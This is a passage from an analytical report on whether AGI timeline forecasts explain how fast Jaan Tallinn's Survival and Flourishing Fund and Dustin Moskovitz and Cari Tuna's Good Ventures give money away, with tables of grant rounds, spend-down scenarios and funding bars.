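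| 2019, fourth quarter | $1–2 million | $2.01 million | none listed |
| 2020, first half | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million | $0.25 million |
| 2020, second half | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million | $0.25 million |
| 2021, first half | $9–10 million | $9.76 million | $0.24 million |
| 2021, second half | $8–12 million | $9.61 million | $0.75 million |
| 2022, first half | $5–10 million | $8.06 million | none listed |
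| 2022, second half | $8 million | $10 million | none listed |
| 2023, first half | $10 million | $21 million | none listed |
| 2023, second half | $9–21 million | $21.29 million | at least $1.55 million |
| 2024, main | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | none listed |
| 2024, AI hardware | $1–4 million | $4.1 million | $1.4 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | none listed |
| 2026, main | $14–28 million | $63.64 million | about $29 million |
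| 2026, three themed rounds | $6–12 million | none listed by mid-November | not known |

The other money in 2020 and 2021 came from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, apart from $500,000 that the Casey and Family Foundation gave in late 2021. The table leaves out another $218,000 from late 2020, which the list attributes only to "SAF". The Future of Life Institute contributed in 2023 and again, along with the donor Blake Borgeson, to the 2024 hardware round, which paid for work on chips with built-in safeguards. Moskovitz gave the other money in 2026.

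The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time, because Tallinn asked the fund to count it. Without that money, the round came to $11.67 million, which is the figure comparable with other years and is well within the round's estimate.

The 2025 result also leaves out $0.59 million of speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations. Adding them gives the $34.92 million that the fund expected to distribute.

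### Why rounds exceed their estimates

Of the thirteen rounds with an estimate, ten exceeded the estimate or the top of its range, three of them by less than 3%. None came in below the range. Caution could easily explain this pattern, because a fund that doesn't want to disappoint applicants has reason to announce a low figure, which it will then exceed whether or not its donor is in a hurry. The fund was already exceeding its estimates in 2020, well before the latest forecasts of AGI.

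In the 2025 round, the fund divided its evaluators into a main group of six and two groups of three, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. It expected the freedom group to recommend $2–4 million, but the group recommended $13.99 million. The main group recommended $14.97 million, also above its expected range of $6–12 million, while the fairness group recommended $1.8 million, below its range. Tallinn evidently did not hold each group to a fixed budget. The size of the round depended partly on what the evaluators wanted to fund and how much he trusted them.

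Tallinn could have spent more. In both 2024 and 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published his evaluators' recommendations for other donors to give beyond what he had funded. Tallinn, who saw no obvious way to spend faster, may have thought these further grants worth less than keeping the money, or doubted that they would do any good.

### The apparent fall after 2023

Counting only the rounds, the fund's total fell from $42.3 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024, just as many people were shortening their AGI timelines. Most of the drop comes from what the totals include. If we remove Lightspeed from 2023 and add the Initiative Committee's grants to 2024, the total rises from $32.7 million to $40.6 million. If we add those grants but leave Lightspeed in, the total falls by only about 4%. Tallinn's own yearly accounts, which also cover grants outside the fund, show an increase.

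Tallinn's share of the main round barely changed between 2025 and 2026, with or without the matching pledges. Excluding those pledges, he committed about $25.2 million in 2025 and $25.1 million in 2026.

Tallinn may have given less in 2026 because Moskovitz joined as a second funder. In the S-process, each additional dollar to a charity is valued less as the charity receives more, whoever gives it. Dovetail got $1 million from Moskovitz and $19,000 from Tallinn, and Less Death got $740,000 from Moskovitz and $13,000 from Tallinn. Without Moskovitz, Tallinn might have given these groups much more. Tallinn's flat spending is therefore weaker evidence of a steady pace than it would be if he had been the only funder.

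The list has no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026, but it may be incomplete. If the committee kept giving at its 2024 rate, Tallinn's spending through the fund would have been considerably higher than the round totals in both years.

### Climate, animals and human enhancement

The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, including $6–12 million through the three themed rounds, each with its own evaluators. It planned to announce the results by the end of November and pay the grants by the end of March 2027.

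The climate round is the hardest to reconcile with a short AGI timeline. It was open to applications for ecosystem restoration, carbon capture and alternative energy, whether or not they involved AI. The organisers described AI's present effect on the environment as tiny and wrote about larger effects over the coming decades. A donor confident that AGI would arrive in two or three years and either solve environmental problems or make them irrelevant would have little reason to fund ecosystem restoration.

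The organisers gave a more urgent reason for the animal welfare round. They argued that how people treat animals now may influence the values developers build into AI systems, and so how those systems treat all sentient life. If they are right, a short AGI timeline is a reason to fund the work sooner. But the round was also open to projects unrelated to AI, such as better farming technology.

The third round was for human self-enhancement, especially of intelligence, which the organisers presented as a way for people to keep pace with AI. They asked what the next century of such enhancements could look like. This research seems unlikely to change human abilities much within three years, so funding it makes most sense if AGI is further away or if governments slow its development. Tallinn campaigns for a slowdown, so he could believe that AGI is close without one and still want to prepare in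 case the campaign succeeds.

The organisers said they wanted to support a wider range of groups and to encourage "an ethos of compassion and humanity", though Tallinn may have other reasons. The themed rounds gave these interests their own budget, but the interests were not entirely new. Earlier rounds had given money to the Earth Law Center, the Longevity Research Institute and a Harvard laboratory's work on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.

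If the themed rounds meet their estimates, they will make up about 15–26% of what Tallinn commits through the fund's 2026 rounds. His commitments would be about 15–32% higher than in 2025, with nearly all of the increase going to these themes. He would be giving faster, but that would be poor evidence that a shorter AGI timeline was the reason, since much of the new money would go to work that takes a long time to produce results.

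## What Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have said about AGI and about spending their fortune

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, but he gives far more through Good Ventures, the foundation he and Cari Tuna started in 2011. Tallinn pledged a minimum for each year but had no plan for how his giving would end. Moskovitz and Tuna have said they want to finish giving within their lifetimes, but they don't seem to have publicly promised an amount for any particular year.

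### From the Giving Pledge to a "spend-down rate"

Moskovitz and Tuna signed the Giving Pledge in December 2010, when he was 26 and she was 25. Bill and Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett had started it that year to persuade billionaires to give more. Signers commit at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death (Loomis 2011, *Charity on a grand scale*). In their pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (2010), the couple wrote that they would donate and invest "with both urgency and mindfulness", but they didn't say when they would give the money away or what share of their wealth they would give. They could have kept the pledge by waiting fifty years and leaving half their money to charity in their wills.

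They may have already fulfilled the pledge. In November 2025, Forbes' *Inside a Billionaire Couple's Plan* put their past donations at more than $4 billion, their foundation's assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion. If money in the foundation counts as given, they have given away more than half of their fortune.

Moskovitz made a stronger promise in 2013, when he wrote on the question-and-answer site Quora, "We intend not to have much left when we die." *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014), the Washington Post profile that quoted him, reported that the couple thought the bulk of their fortune, then about $8.1 billion, should go back to society within their lifetimes. They hoped to work up to giving hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $200 million a year with no investment return, $8.1 billion would last about forty years, so the plan suited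 people who expected to keep giving into old age.

Moskovitz and Tuna were born in the mid-1980s, so a promise to give away their fortune within their lifetimes could leave them decades to do it. They will be in their mid-seventies in 2060 and about 90 in 2075. They could have made the same promise whether they expected AGI in 2028 or in 2058.

Their more recent wording sounds more urgent. In *Our Story*, a letter on the Good Ventures website from about the end of 2025, they wrote that they would carry on "until we've moved the last dollar out the door", but again gave no date. Forbes reported that they wanted to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they could, which was proving hard because it kept growing. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, a Fortune article by Coacci, gave their goal as donating "as much as quickly as they can".

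Both versions are journalists' paraphrases, and they commit Moskovitz and Tuna to very little, because the couple decide what counts as possible. If they fund only grants that clear a high bar, even a year of slow giving can count as giving as fast as possible.

In a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said Coefficient Giving's staff had spent the early years building up their capacity to give away the couple's money. They could now take on more donors, she said, "as Dustin and I approach a spend-down rate".

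She did not say what the rate was or when the money would run out. The table shows how much the couple would have to give each year to finish by various dates. It starts from the $21 billion that Forbes reported for the foundation and Moskovitz together, leaves out their donor-advised funds, and counts years from the end of 2025.

| Money runs out in | Yearly giving, no return | Yearly giving, 7% return |
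|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $4.2 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2035 | $2.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2060 | $0.60 billion | $1.61 billion |
| 2075 | $0.42 billion | $1.52 billion |
| Never (the fortune stays level) | nothing | $1.47 billion |

If their investments returned 7% a year, Moskovitz and Tuna could give away $1.47 billion a year without shrinking their fortune. Giving about $140 million more each year would use it up by 2060, so a donor can give enough to spend down a fortune without being in a hurry. To spend it all by 2030, they would have to give about $5 billion a year. They gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, a rate that would use up the fortune by 2060 only if their investments earned nothing.

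Tuna also spoke in the interview about moving faster "to spend down our resources", but her example was lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy identified it as a possible area in 2019 and then waited for more research. She regretted the delay because lead does children irreversible harm, which is a reason to give sooner whatever happens with AI.

### Moskovitz: from "sci-fi" to short timelines

Moskovitz told Stratechery, in *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, that he had been investing in AI since 2012, when he backed a company called Vicarious. He and Tuna were then starting to donate to causes close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement were worried about AI, but Moskovitz at first thought their fears were "sci-fi". He assumed developers would keep a dangerous system off the internet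 and turn it off if anything went wrong.

Moskovitz was still pessimistic about language models around the time OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. He said then that they couldn't do maths and would never scale. He later reviewed predictions like these and found that he had been "totally wrong". He also stopped assuming that developers would be cautious, since the first thing they did with their systems was connect them to the internet.

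By February 2023, Moskovitz was giving his timelines as a reason for spending. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, had just announced a leave of absence to work on AI safety. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the organisation would now spend less on longtermist causes, those chosen mainly for their effect on the far future. Moskovitz expected it to spend more. He wrote that "we're currently underfunding x-risk", meaning risks of human extinction or something about as bad, because the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking programme, no longer existed and because he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years". He added that they hadn't spent their full theoretical budget the year before.

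This is the clearest case of either donor naming AI timelines as a cause of higher spending, which is the criterion in the REASONS test. But Moskovitz expected the increase in one part of the budget, and he did not say that he and Tuna should spend the whole fortune sooner.

In August 2023, Moskovitz told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that extremely powerful AI could arrive "literally maybe next year" if takeoff was very fast, or "maybe 10 years from now" on a more moderate path. He gave no probabilities. He was explaining a disagreement with the physicist David Deutsch, who wants no constraints on AI. Moskovitz agreed that people could solve the problems AI raises, but thought they might not have time. He said people usually get decades to solve very hard problems, and even ten years wasn't obviously enough.

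Moskovitz told Ferriss that he thought the risks were very serious but less likely than Eliezer Yudkowsky did. He was particularly worried that language models would soon help people make biological weapons, and that companies that spent time and money on safety would be at a competitive disadvantage. He didn't put much weight on future generations, because he thought the threats were "quite soon" and would affect people alive today.

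Moskovitz told Stratechery in October 2025 that he was "pretty much a short timelines person". Later in the conversation, he said that his timelines were "inclusive of short timelines" and that this made it worth acting, but that he didn't know what was going to happen. The second claim is weaker, because someone whose timelines include short ones may only think it possible that AGI will come soon, while a short timelines person presumably thinks it probable.

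It is also unclear what Moskovitz was forecasting. He said he did not expect a bigger model to become artificial superintelligence on its own, because he thought the software built around a model mattered a great deal. But he thought developers were on the path to superintelligence and would reach it. His most precise forecast in the interview was that people would stop making slide decks themselves within two years, which is far short of AGI.

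Moskovitz connected his AGI timelines to his decision to step down earlier in 2025 as chief executive of Asana, the software company he co-founded. He said that the work was exhausting and that he had never wanted to manage people, but also that his philanthropy had become more complex and urgent. He said the "prime driver" was watching AI develop over five years and concluding that he had to focus on it. Giving up a job he had held for thirteen years is better evidence that he believes AI is urgent than a remark in an interview, though his other reasons might have been enough for him to leave.

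Moskovitz also told Stratechery that he didn't know if capitalism would still exist far enough into the future. He did not give this as a reason to spend money sooner.

### Tuna: urgency learned from colleagues

Tuna has said less about AI, and she seems never to have given a date for AGI. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy, her heart was in global health and development. She was glad that colleagues were working on AI safety but "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". When they began funding this work in 2015, the time when it would matter seemed far off.

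Tuna said that as AI progress kept accelerating, the urgency "became very real to me, too". She was persuaded by the accumulating evidence and her trust in "the colleagues who were closest to it", not by any single argument. Her view therefore partly reflects theirs, so the two should not be counted as independent forecasts.

Asked about the next five to ten years, Tuna said she hoped that malaria and tuberculosis would be close to elimination worldwide, and that the couple's giving would have helped the world get through transformative AI in a way that was good for people. She also said that she felt no less urgency about global health than before. She would probably have answered differently if she expected AGI to arrive in 2028 and make other giving pointless, by either curing these diseases or killing everyone.

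Tuna talks about AI risk more in terms of regulation than of when AGI will arrive. According to Forbes, she compares AI with nuclear energy, where early accidents led the United States to regulate the industry almost out of existence. She thinks more thoughtful rules early on could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. It follows that money for AI policy is most useful before the first big accident, whether AGI is three years away or twenty.

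### The forecasts their advisers made

While the founders were still sceptical or unsure, staff at Open Philanthropy were making forecasts. In 2016, Karnofsky published a judgement that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Ajeya Cotra, who joined as a researcher that year, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* that Karnofsky had relied on conversations with technical advisers who knew both AI and effective altruism. The forecast was an important part of the case for making AI risk a focus area and for having senior staff spend a lot of time on it.

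A 10% chance is enough to justify working on a risk that could kill everyone, but it gives a donor little reason to spend faster. Suppose a donor in 2016 planned to give away a fortune evenly over fifty years, or 2% of starting wealth a year. Under Dickens's method, the donor would move 10% of the money to a twenty-year plan and leave the rest where it was, which would raise yearly giving to 2.3%.

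Cotra began working on timelines in 2018 or early 2019. Open Philanthropy hoped to expand towards "peak giving", the highest yearly spending in its long-term plan, in line with the couple's goal of giving away their fortune in their lifetimes. The staff wanted to know which areas should get most of the extra money. They had divided their giving among three "worldviews", one centred on the long-term future, one on people alive today and one on animals. The case for putting more of the money into the long-term future was stronger if transformative AI was likely to come soon. Cotra called timelines "basically the most urgent question" among those that could affect where the budget went.

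The plan to spend more came first and prompted the forecast. Cotra was trying to help decide how to divide a growing budget, and the lifetime goal had already set roughly how fast the budget should grow. She had expected a fairly simple check of the technical advisers' arguments, but complications kept coming up and the project became a long report, *Forecasting Transformative AI With Biological Anchors*.

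By February 2023, Karnofsky was more worried. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that transformative AI could arrive within the decade. He didn't think this was more than 50% likely, but it was "too likely for my comfort". When a reader asked if shorter timelines were behind his leave, he said they were part of the reason, along with the opportunities he saw and Open Philanthropy's stage of development.

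If "within the decade" meant by 2030, Karnofsky was considering a date six years earlier than the 2036 in his 2016 forecast. He also gave a maximum probability of 50%, whereas in 2016 he gave a minimum of 10%. His timelines had probably shortened, but these two statements aren't enough to tell by how much. Someone whose estimates in both years were 15% by 2030 and 25% by 2036 could have made both statements.

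Karnofsky, who advised the couple as a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, left in April 2024, as Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He now works at Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. Alexander Berger has run Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, since Karnofsky went on leave.

Cotra gave a more recent view in February 2026, which Wilbin (2026) quoted in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*. She saw a "pretty good chance" that by 2050 AI would have automated all intellectual work, making the world as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. She was describing a world that AGI had already transformed, and that change could begin many years before 2050, so her view doesn't necessarily put AGI later than the forecasts of 2027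 or 2028. This was her personal view, not Coefficient Giving's current forecast.

### Whose forecast the budget could follow

Moskovitz and Tuna could base their spending on their own beliefs about AGI or on the forecasts of people who study the subject. Suppose Moskovitz were sure that AGI was five years away and his advisers were sure it was twenty. Under Dickens's method, the couple would give away 20% of their starting wealth a year on Moskovitz's forecast and 5% on the advisers'. If they started with $21 billion, that would be $4.2 billion or about $1 billion a year.

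Moskovitz and Tuna seem to have delegated their early AI grants, so the grants are poor evidence of what the couple themselves expected. Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, when Tuna did not share her colleagues' urgency and about two years before Moskovitz dismissed language models as something that would never scale. Even a donor who thought the staff's 10% estimate was too high could have funded the work, because so much was at stake if the staff were right.

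By 2023, Moskovitz's beliefs were harder to separate from those of the people he made decisions with. He gave his own timelines as a reason to spend more on extreme risks, but he also wrote that his view was "mostly shared", and that this was one of the few decisions "the 4 of us (including Cari)" had always made together. The other two were presumably Karnofsky and Berger. An increase in this spending after 2023 could reflect the beliefs of any of the four.

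Moskovitz became less willing to delegate in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas of work. In comments on a forum for effective altruists, he wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much" and that he wanted "agency over our grants". His complaints were about having to answer for work he did not feel strongly about, such as insect welfare, and about paying for events that gave a platform to people he loathed, not about his advisers' AI timelines.

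In the 2025 interview, Moskovitz said that he used to get drawn into disagreements with Open Philanthropy's programme officers, the staff who choose grants, but lacked the time to argue his side. He now had the time, and he was building prototypes with AI coding tools to understand the technology better. His beliefs have therefore probably had more influence on AI grants since 2025. He did not say whether he thought AGI was closer than the programme officers did, so it is unclear whether his influence would speed up the giving or slow it down.

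Moskovitz and Tuna have the most control over the total amount given. Good Ventures set spending targets, and for years Open Philanthropy's job was to find enough good grants to meet them. If Open Philanthropy's advisers came to expect AGI sooner, they could recommend moving money from other causes to AI safety, and the total might not change. To give away the fortune faster, Moskovitz and Tuna would have to raise the targets.

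Raising a spending target doesn't guarantee that the money gets spent. Moskovitz has said that spending fell short of the full budget in 2022. The overall pace also depends on how many grants meet the funding bar. The advisers' forecast is more likely to affect the share of the budget that goes to AI than the overall pace.

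## How fast Good Ventures has spent, and the reasons given

Moskovitz and Tuna have given money away much faster in the past two years, and their advisers have published several explanations. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024 (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). In September 2026, Smith reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion that year (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

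| Year | All giving through the adviser | AI safety, security and field-building | Technical AI safety only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about $400 million | not known | not known |
| 2022 | over $650 million | not known | $62 million, without evaluations |
| 2023 | over $750 million | not known | $43 million, without evaluations |
| 2024 | about $670 million (implied) | $168 million | $46 million |
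| 2025 | over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | about $2 billion (expected) | over $1 billion (expected) | not known |

The totals for 2021 and 2022 come from Berger (2023), *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, and the 2023 total comes from Berger (2024), *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. The 2024 total is inferred from the growth in 2025. The broader AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The technical figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outsider's count of the grants in the public database. The analyst sorted the grants mostly by name and left out those for evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do.

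Other donors supplied about 15% of this money in 2024, according to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. In 2025 they supplied more than $200 million, which leaves roughly $800 million from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The $2 billion for 2026 probably doesn't count everything Coefficient Giving has promised. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, had committed more than $150 million to preventing pandemics by September, and had promised $1 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for well-proven ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. These add up to more than $2 billion, before any grants for farm animals, science or economic growth. But by 30 November, Coefficient Giving had funded only $373.4 million of the GiveWell grants, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*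 (Reid, 2026). The figures are fairly consistent if the $2 billion includes only grants Coefficient Giving has made.

ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on tax filings, lists charitable payments of $168 million in the year to June 2021, $344 million and $338 million in the next two years, and $377 million in the year to June 2024. These were 5–8% of what the foundation held at the start of each year, which is at or above the legal minimum. But the couple were moving money into the foundation much faster than it was giving money to charities. Over those four years it received about $3.15 billion in contributions and paid out about $1.23 billion, and its assets grew from $3.3 billion to $7.9 billion.

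The filings leave out some of the couple's giving. Good Ventures reports $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, well above what the foundation paid out in either tax year overlapping 2023. Some of those grants probably ran for several years, and some of the money may have come from the couple's other accounts.

### Pace and horizon

The table compares the couple's giving with the $21 billion that Forbes reported in November 2025, the foundation's $10 billion alone, and a fortune of $40 billion, in case their assets have risen a lot since. Each horizon is a range that covers investment returns from 0% to 7%.

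| Assets | Share given at $0.8 billion a year (2025) | Horizon | Share given at $2 billion a year (2026) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 8% | 12.5 to 30 years | 20% | 5 to 6 years |
| $21 billion | 3.8% | 26 years to never | 9.5% | 10.5 to 19 years |
| $40 billion | 2% | 50 years to never | 5% | 20 years to never |

The middle row is the best guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It leaves out the couple's donor-advised funds and compares 2026 giving with their 2025 fortune. The 2026 columns also count the whole $2 billion as the couple's giving. If other donors supply a fifth of it, as they did in 2025, the couple are giving 7.6% of $21 billion and the horizon is 13 to 36 years.

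In March 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders' lifetime goal required. Its yearly spending has roughly tripled since then. If Moskovitz and Tuna gave away $2 billion a year and earned a 7% return, a $21 billion fortune would run out around 2045, when they will be about 60. So unless their fortune has grown a great deal, the lifetime goal no longer explains how much they give.

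### How a funding bar sets the pace

Coefficient Giving's staff usually set a funding bar and look for grants that clear it, rather than choosing a yearly total directly. For global health, they measure the bar in multiples of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At a bar of 1,000x, each dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to such a person, which means a year of healthy life can cost at most $100. At 2,000x, the limit is $50.

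The right bar depends on how much money is available. GiveWell, which has its own bar in its own units, sets it at the level where it expects to be able to fund every opportunity above it (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). When GiveWell came to expect more money in 2026, it lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, and estimated that this might add about $90 million of grants that year.

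Suppose a foundation finds $300 million of grants a year that reach 2,000x and another $500 million between 1,000x and 2,000x. If its bar is 2,000x, it spends $300 million a year. Lowering the bar to 1,000x raises that to $800 million, even though its staff have found no new charities.

Berger wrote that global health grants cluster near the bar, so a small change in it adds or removes many of them. Grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, the part of the portfolio that includes AI safety, are more spread out, with some far above the bar and others far below, so moving it changes spending less.

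GiveWell's allocation has therefore varied more than most. It rose from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, when Open Philanthropy (2021) tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years. The 2022 allocation was $350 million, and in October 2023 Open Philanthropy cut its support back to $100 million a year.

A forecast of AGI can also change the bar for grants, because it changes the value of saved money. If the staff decide that AGI will soon make later grants worthless, they should lower the bar. They should also lower it if the foundation's investments double, so an outsider who sees the bar fall can't tell which of these happened.

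### 2022 and 2023: less money, shorter timelines

In 2022 and 2023, the couple's wealth and AGI forecasts supported opposite changes in how fast they gave, so those years are the best available test of which mattered more to their giving.

The adviser's available assets fell by about half over 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and by March 2024 they had regained about half the loss. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and many people shortened their AGI timelines. If forecasts had mattered most, the bar for AI safety grants should have dropped and the grants should have grown.

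In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants, including those for AI safety. Karnofsky's reasons, which he repeated in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023), were that there were more projects to choose from, that Meta shares had fallen, and that both the community and Open Philanthropy's spending had been growing. Staff lifted the pause early in 2023 but kept a higher bar for new grants. The bar for global health grants also roughly doubled, to about 2,100x, by October 2023.

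AI safety grants did not surge either. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grantmaking against catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet", and that the expansion in 2023 had been more about hiring. The outsider calculated that technical AI safety grants other than evaluations fell by 30% in 2023, and projected only $10.8 million for 2024. That projection was probably too low. The adviser later put its technical AI safety grants for 2024 at $46 million, of which about $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents. The remaining $21 million or so was still only a third of the 2022 figure, though the two counts may not classify grants in the same way.

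In February 2023, Moskovitz predicted an increase in spending and gave his shorter timelines as one of the reasons. The increase took about two years to show up clearly in the grants.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund also contributed to the delay. Staff had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks, and its collapse more than halved the total funding they expected for the field. They usually assume that a 1% cut in a field's funding makes the next dollar about 1% more valuable, so by their reasoning the collapse roughly doubled the value of a further grant. This was a reason to spend more, but the collapse also left them with many stronger applications, and they wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years.

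The programme was also short of staff. Its grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its grantmaking staff only doubled. In 2025, Berger called the 2024 rate of spending on technical AI safety "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and he thought the organisation had been slow to see that better AI models were making this research more productive. He did not say that the staff had doubted AGI was near.

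The forecasts did have some influence on the plans. At the end of 2022, the staff began reviewing how to divide the money between health and catastrophic risks. They concluded that they should aim to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if enough grants cleared the higher bar. One consideration was AI progress, which Berger wrote had led him to expect more transformative outcomes. That is a belief about how much AI will change the world, and it doesn't require expecting AGI sooner.

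The couple's overall pace of giving rose in these years, mainly because their assets fell. If they had about $21 billion in late 2025, the percentage changes their adviser has reported imply roughly $19 billion at the end of 2021, $9 billion a year later and $14 billion at the end of 2023. Giving through the adviser would then have been about 3.5% of start-of-year assets in 2022, 8% in 2023 and just under 5% in 2024. Both dollars and pace rose in 2023, which is the pattern the CHANGE test is meant to detect, while the staff were raising their bars for grants and holding back.

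The dollar growth was also part of an older plan. In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Open Philanthropy aimed to double its 2021 giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025, to about $1.2 billion. The record 2025 total was probably a little below that target.

### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

The adviser has explained its recent increases in five announcements.

| Date | What changed | Main reasons, in the adviser's order |
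|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026; health bar from 2,100x to 2,000x | Higher assets; Good Ventures' wish to give faster; more interest from other donors |
| July 2026 | GiveWell allocation raised to $1 billion; health bar cut to 1,000x | More funding expected later; AI progress; Good Ventures' wish to give faster |
| September 2026 | AI safety commitments heading for over $1 billion | Shorter AI timelines; more funding expected later |
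| September 2026 | Faster giving across global health, and a call for new funds | More funding expected later |
| November 2026 | $3.5 billion more for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028 | The couple's wish to give faster, supported by the funding expected later and the time charities need to grow |

The first increase was modest. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. GiveWell received more partly because Coefficient Giving's staff had compared their own estimates with GiveWell's and decided that they had been undervaluing GiveWell's charities, which now looked 44% better. This correction moves money between causes, so it isn't evidence that Good Ventures wanted to spend faster. Coefficient Giving also expected the $175 million to be a little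 over 10% of its 2026 giving, which implies that it was already planning to give about $1.6 billion.

Seven months later, it multiplied the allocation by almost six. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives as the most important reason that the adviser now expected much more future funding from Good Ventures and others. Much of that funding depends on the value of what it called "extremely volatile assets". Smith's article identifies the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI as the main source of the coming money.

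Expecting more money later is a reason to spend sooner, because each extra dollar given in a year does a little less good than the one before. Suppose a donor has $4 billion to spend on health over four years. The donor should give $1 billion a year. Now suppose other donors will add $1 billion in each of the last two years. Together, the donors should give $1.5 billion every year, so the first donor should give $1.5 billion in each of the first two years and $500 million in each of the last two. This raises the donor's early giving by half without relying on any forecast of AGI.

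The adviser also argued that charities need time to hire people and expand into new regions, and will be able to use the later money well if they grow now. GiveWell has been growing for the same reason, and its research team went from 38 people to 79 in two years.

If the new money never arrives, the donor in the example will have spent too much too early and will have only $500 million for each of the last two years. Coefficient Giving accepts this risk in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). The future funding depends on what the assets turn out to be worth, what share the owners give away soon, and what share of that goes to global health. The staff thought the funding was as likely to be much larger than they expected as to be low or zero.

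In July, the adviser called the increase a "one-off surge". This fits the example, in which the first donor cuts back once the others arrive. But in November the adviser promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion, so the surge will last until at least the end of 2028.

The health bar is now back where it was in 2022–23. If shorter timelines had greatly reduced the value of saving money, we might expect the bar to be lower than the one the staff used before most people had heard of ChatGPT. The bar's return to that level is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the staff have since found better grants, which raises the bar. A bar of about 1,000x accompanied $350 million for GiveWell's charities in 2022 and $1 billion in 2026.

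### Why AI could make health grants more urgent

The July announcement gave rapid progress in AI as "a secondary factor". It may seem odd that a forecast about AI should affect how fast a donor buys mosquito nets, but the argument is fairly simple:

1. If people develop transformative AI safely, it could make the whole world much richer.
2. Families and governments that are poor today could then pay for their own health care, so a dollar of aid would do less good than it does now.
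3. A donor with a fixed budget for global health should therefore spend more of it before that happens.
4. The more likely transformative AI is, and the sooner it is likely to come, the larger the share the donor should spend now.

For example, suppose a donor has $1 billion and can save a year of healthy life for $100. Spending it all today saves 10 million healthy years. If the donor instead invests it at 7% for ten years, it grows to $1.97 billion. If a healthy year then costs $180, because other people have paid for the cheapest opportunities, the money saves 10.9 million healthy years, so waiting is slightly better.

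If there is also a 30% chance that transformative AI will have removed the need for aid by then, the expected benefit of waiting drops to 7.7 million healthy years, and the donor should spend the money today. In this example, any chance above about 9% would reverse the decision. A donor doesn't need to be confident that AGI is near to favor spending now, as long as spending and waiting were almost equally good to begin with.

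The argument depends on a fixed budget, as Coefficient Giving noted. If an AI boom multiplied the donor's investments by five over the ten years, the donor would have $5 billion, and waiting would save about 19 million healthy years even with the 30% chance that the money is useless. So someone who expects AI to transform the economy has reasons both to spend sooner and to stay invested. Which reason is stronger depends on what the donor owns.

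Coefficient Giving discussed only the case in which AI development goes well. Saved money would be just as useless after a catastrophe, which strengthens the argument for spending now.

The adviser wrote that "Alexander and Otis do not have the same timelines", referring to Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, and that the implications for health grants were "more nuanced". It did not publish either man's forecast or say whose was shorter. In his March letter, Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that continued fast progress now looked to him like the default, but he gave no date for AGI.

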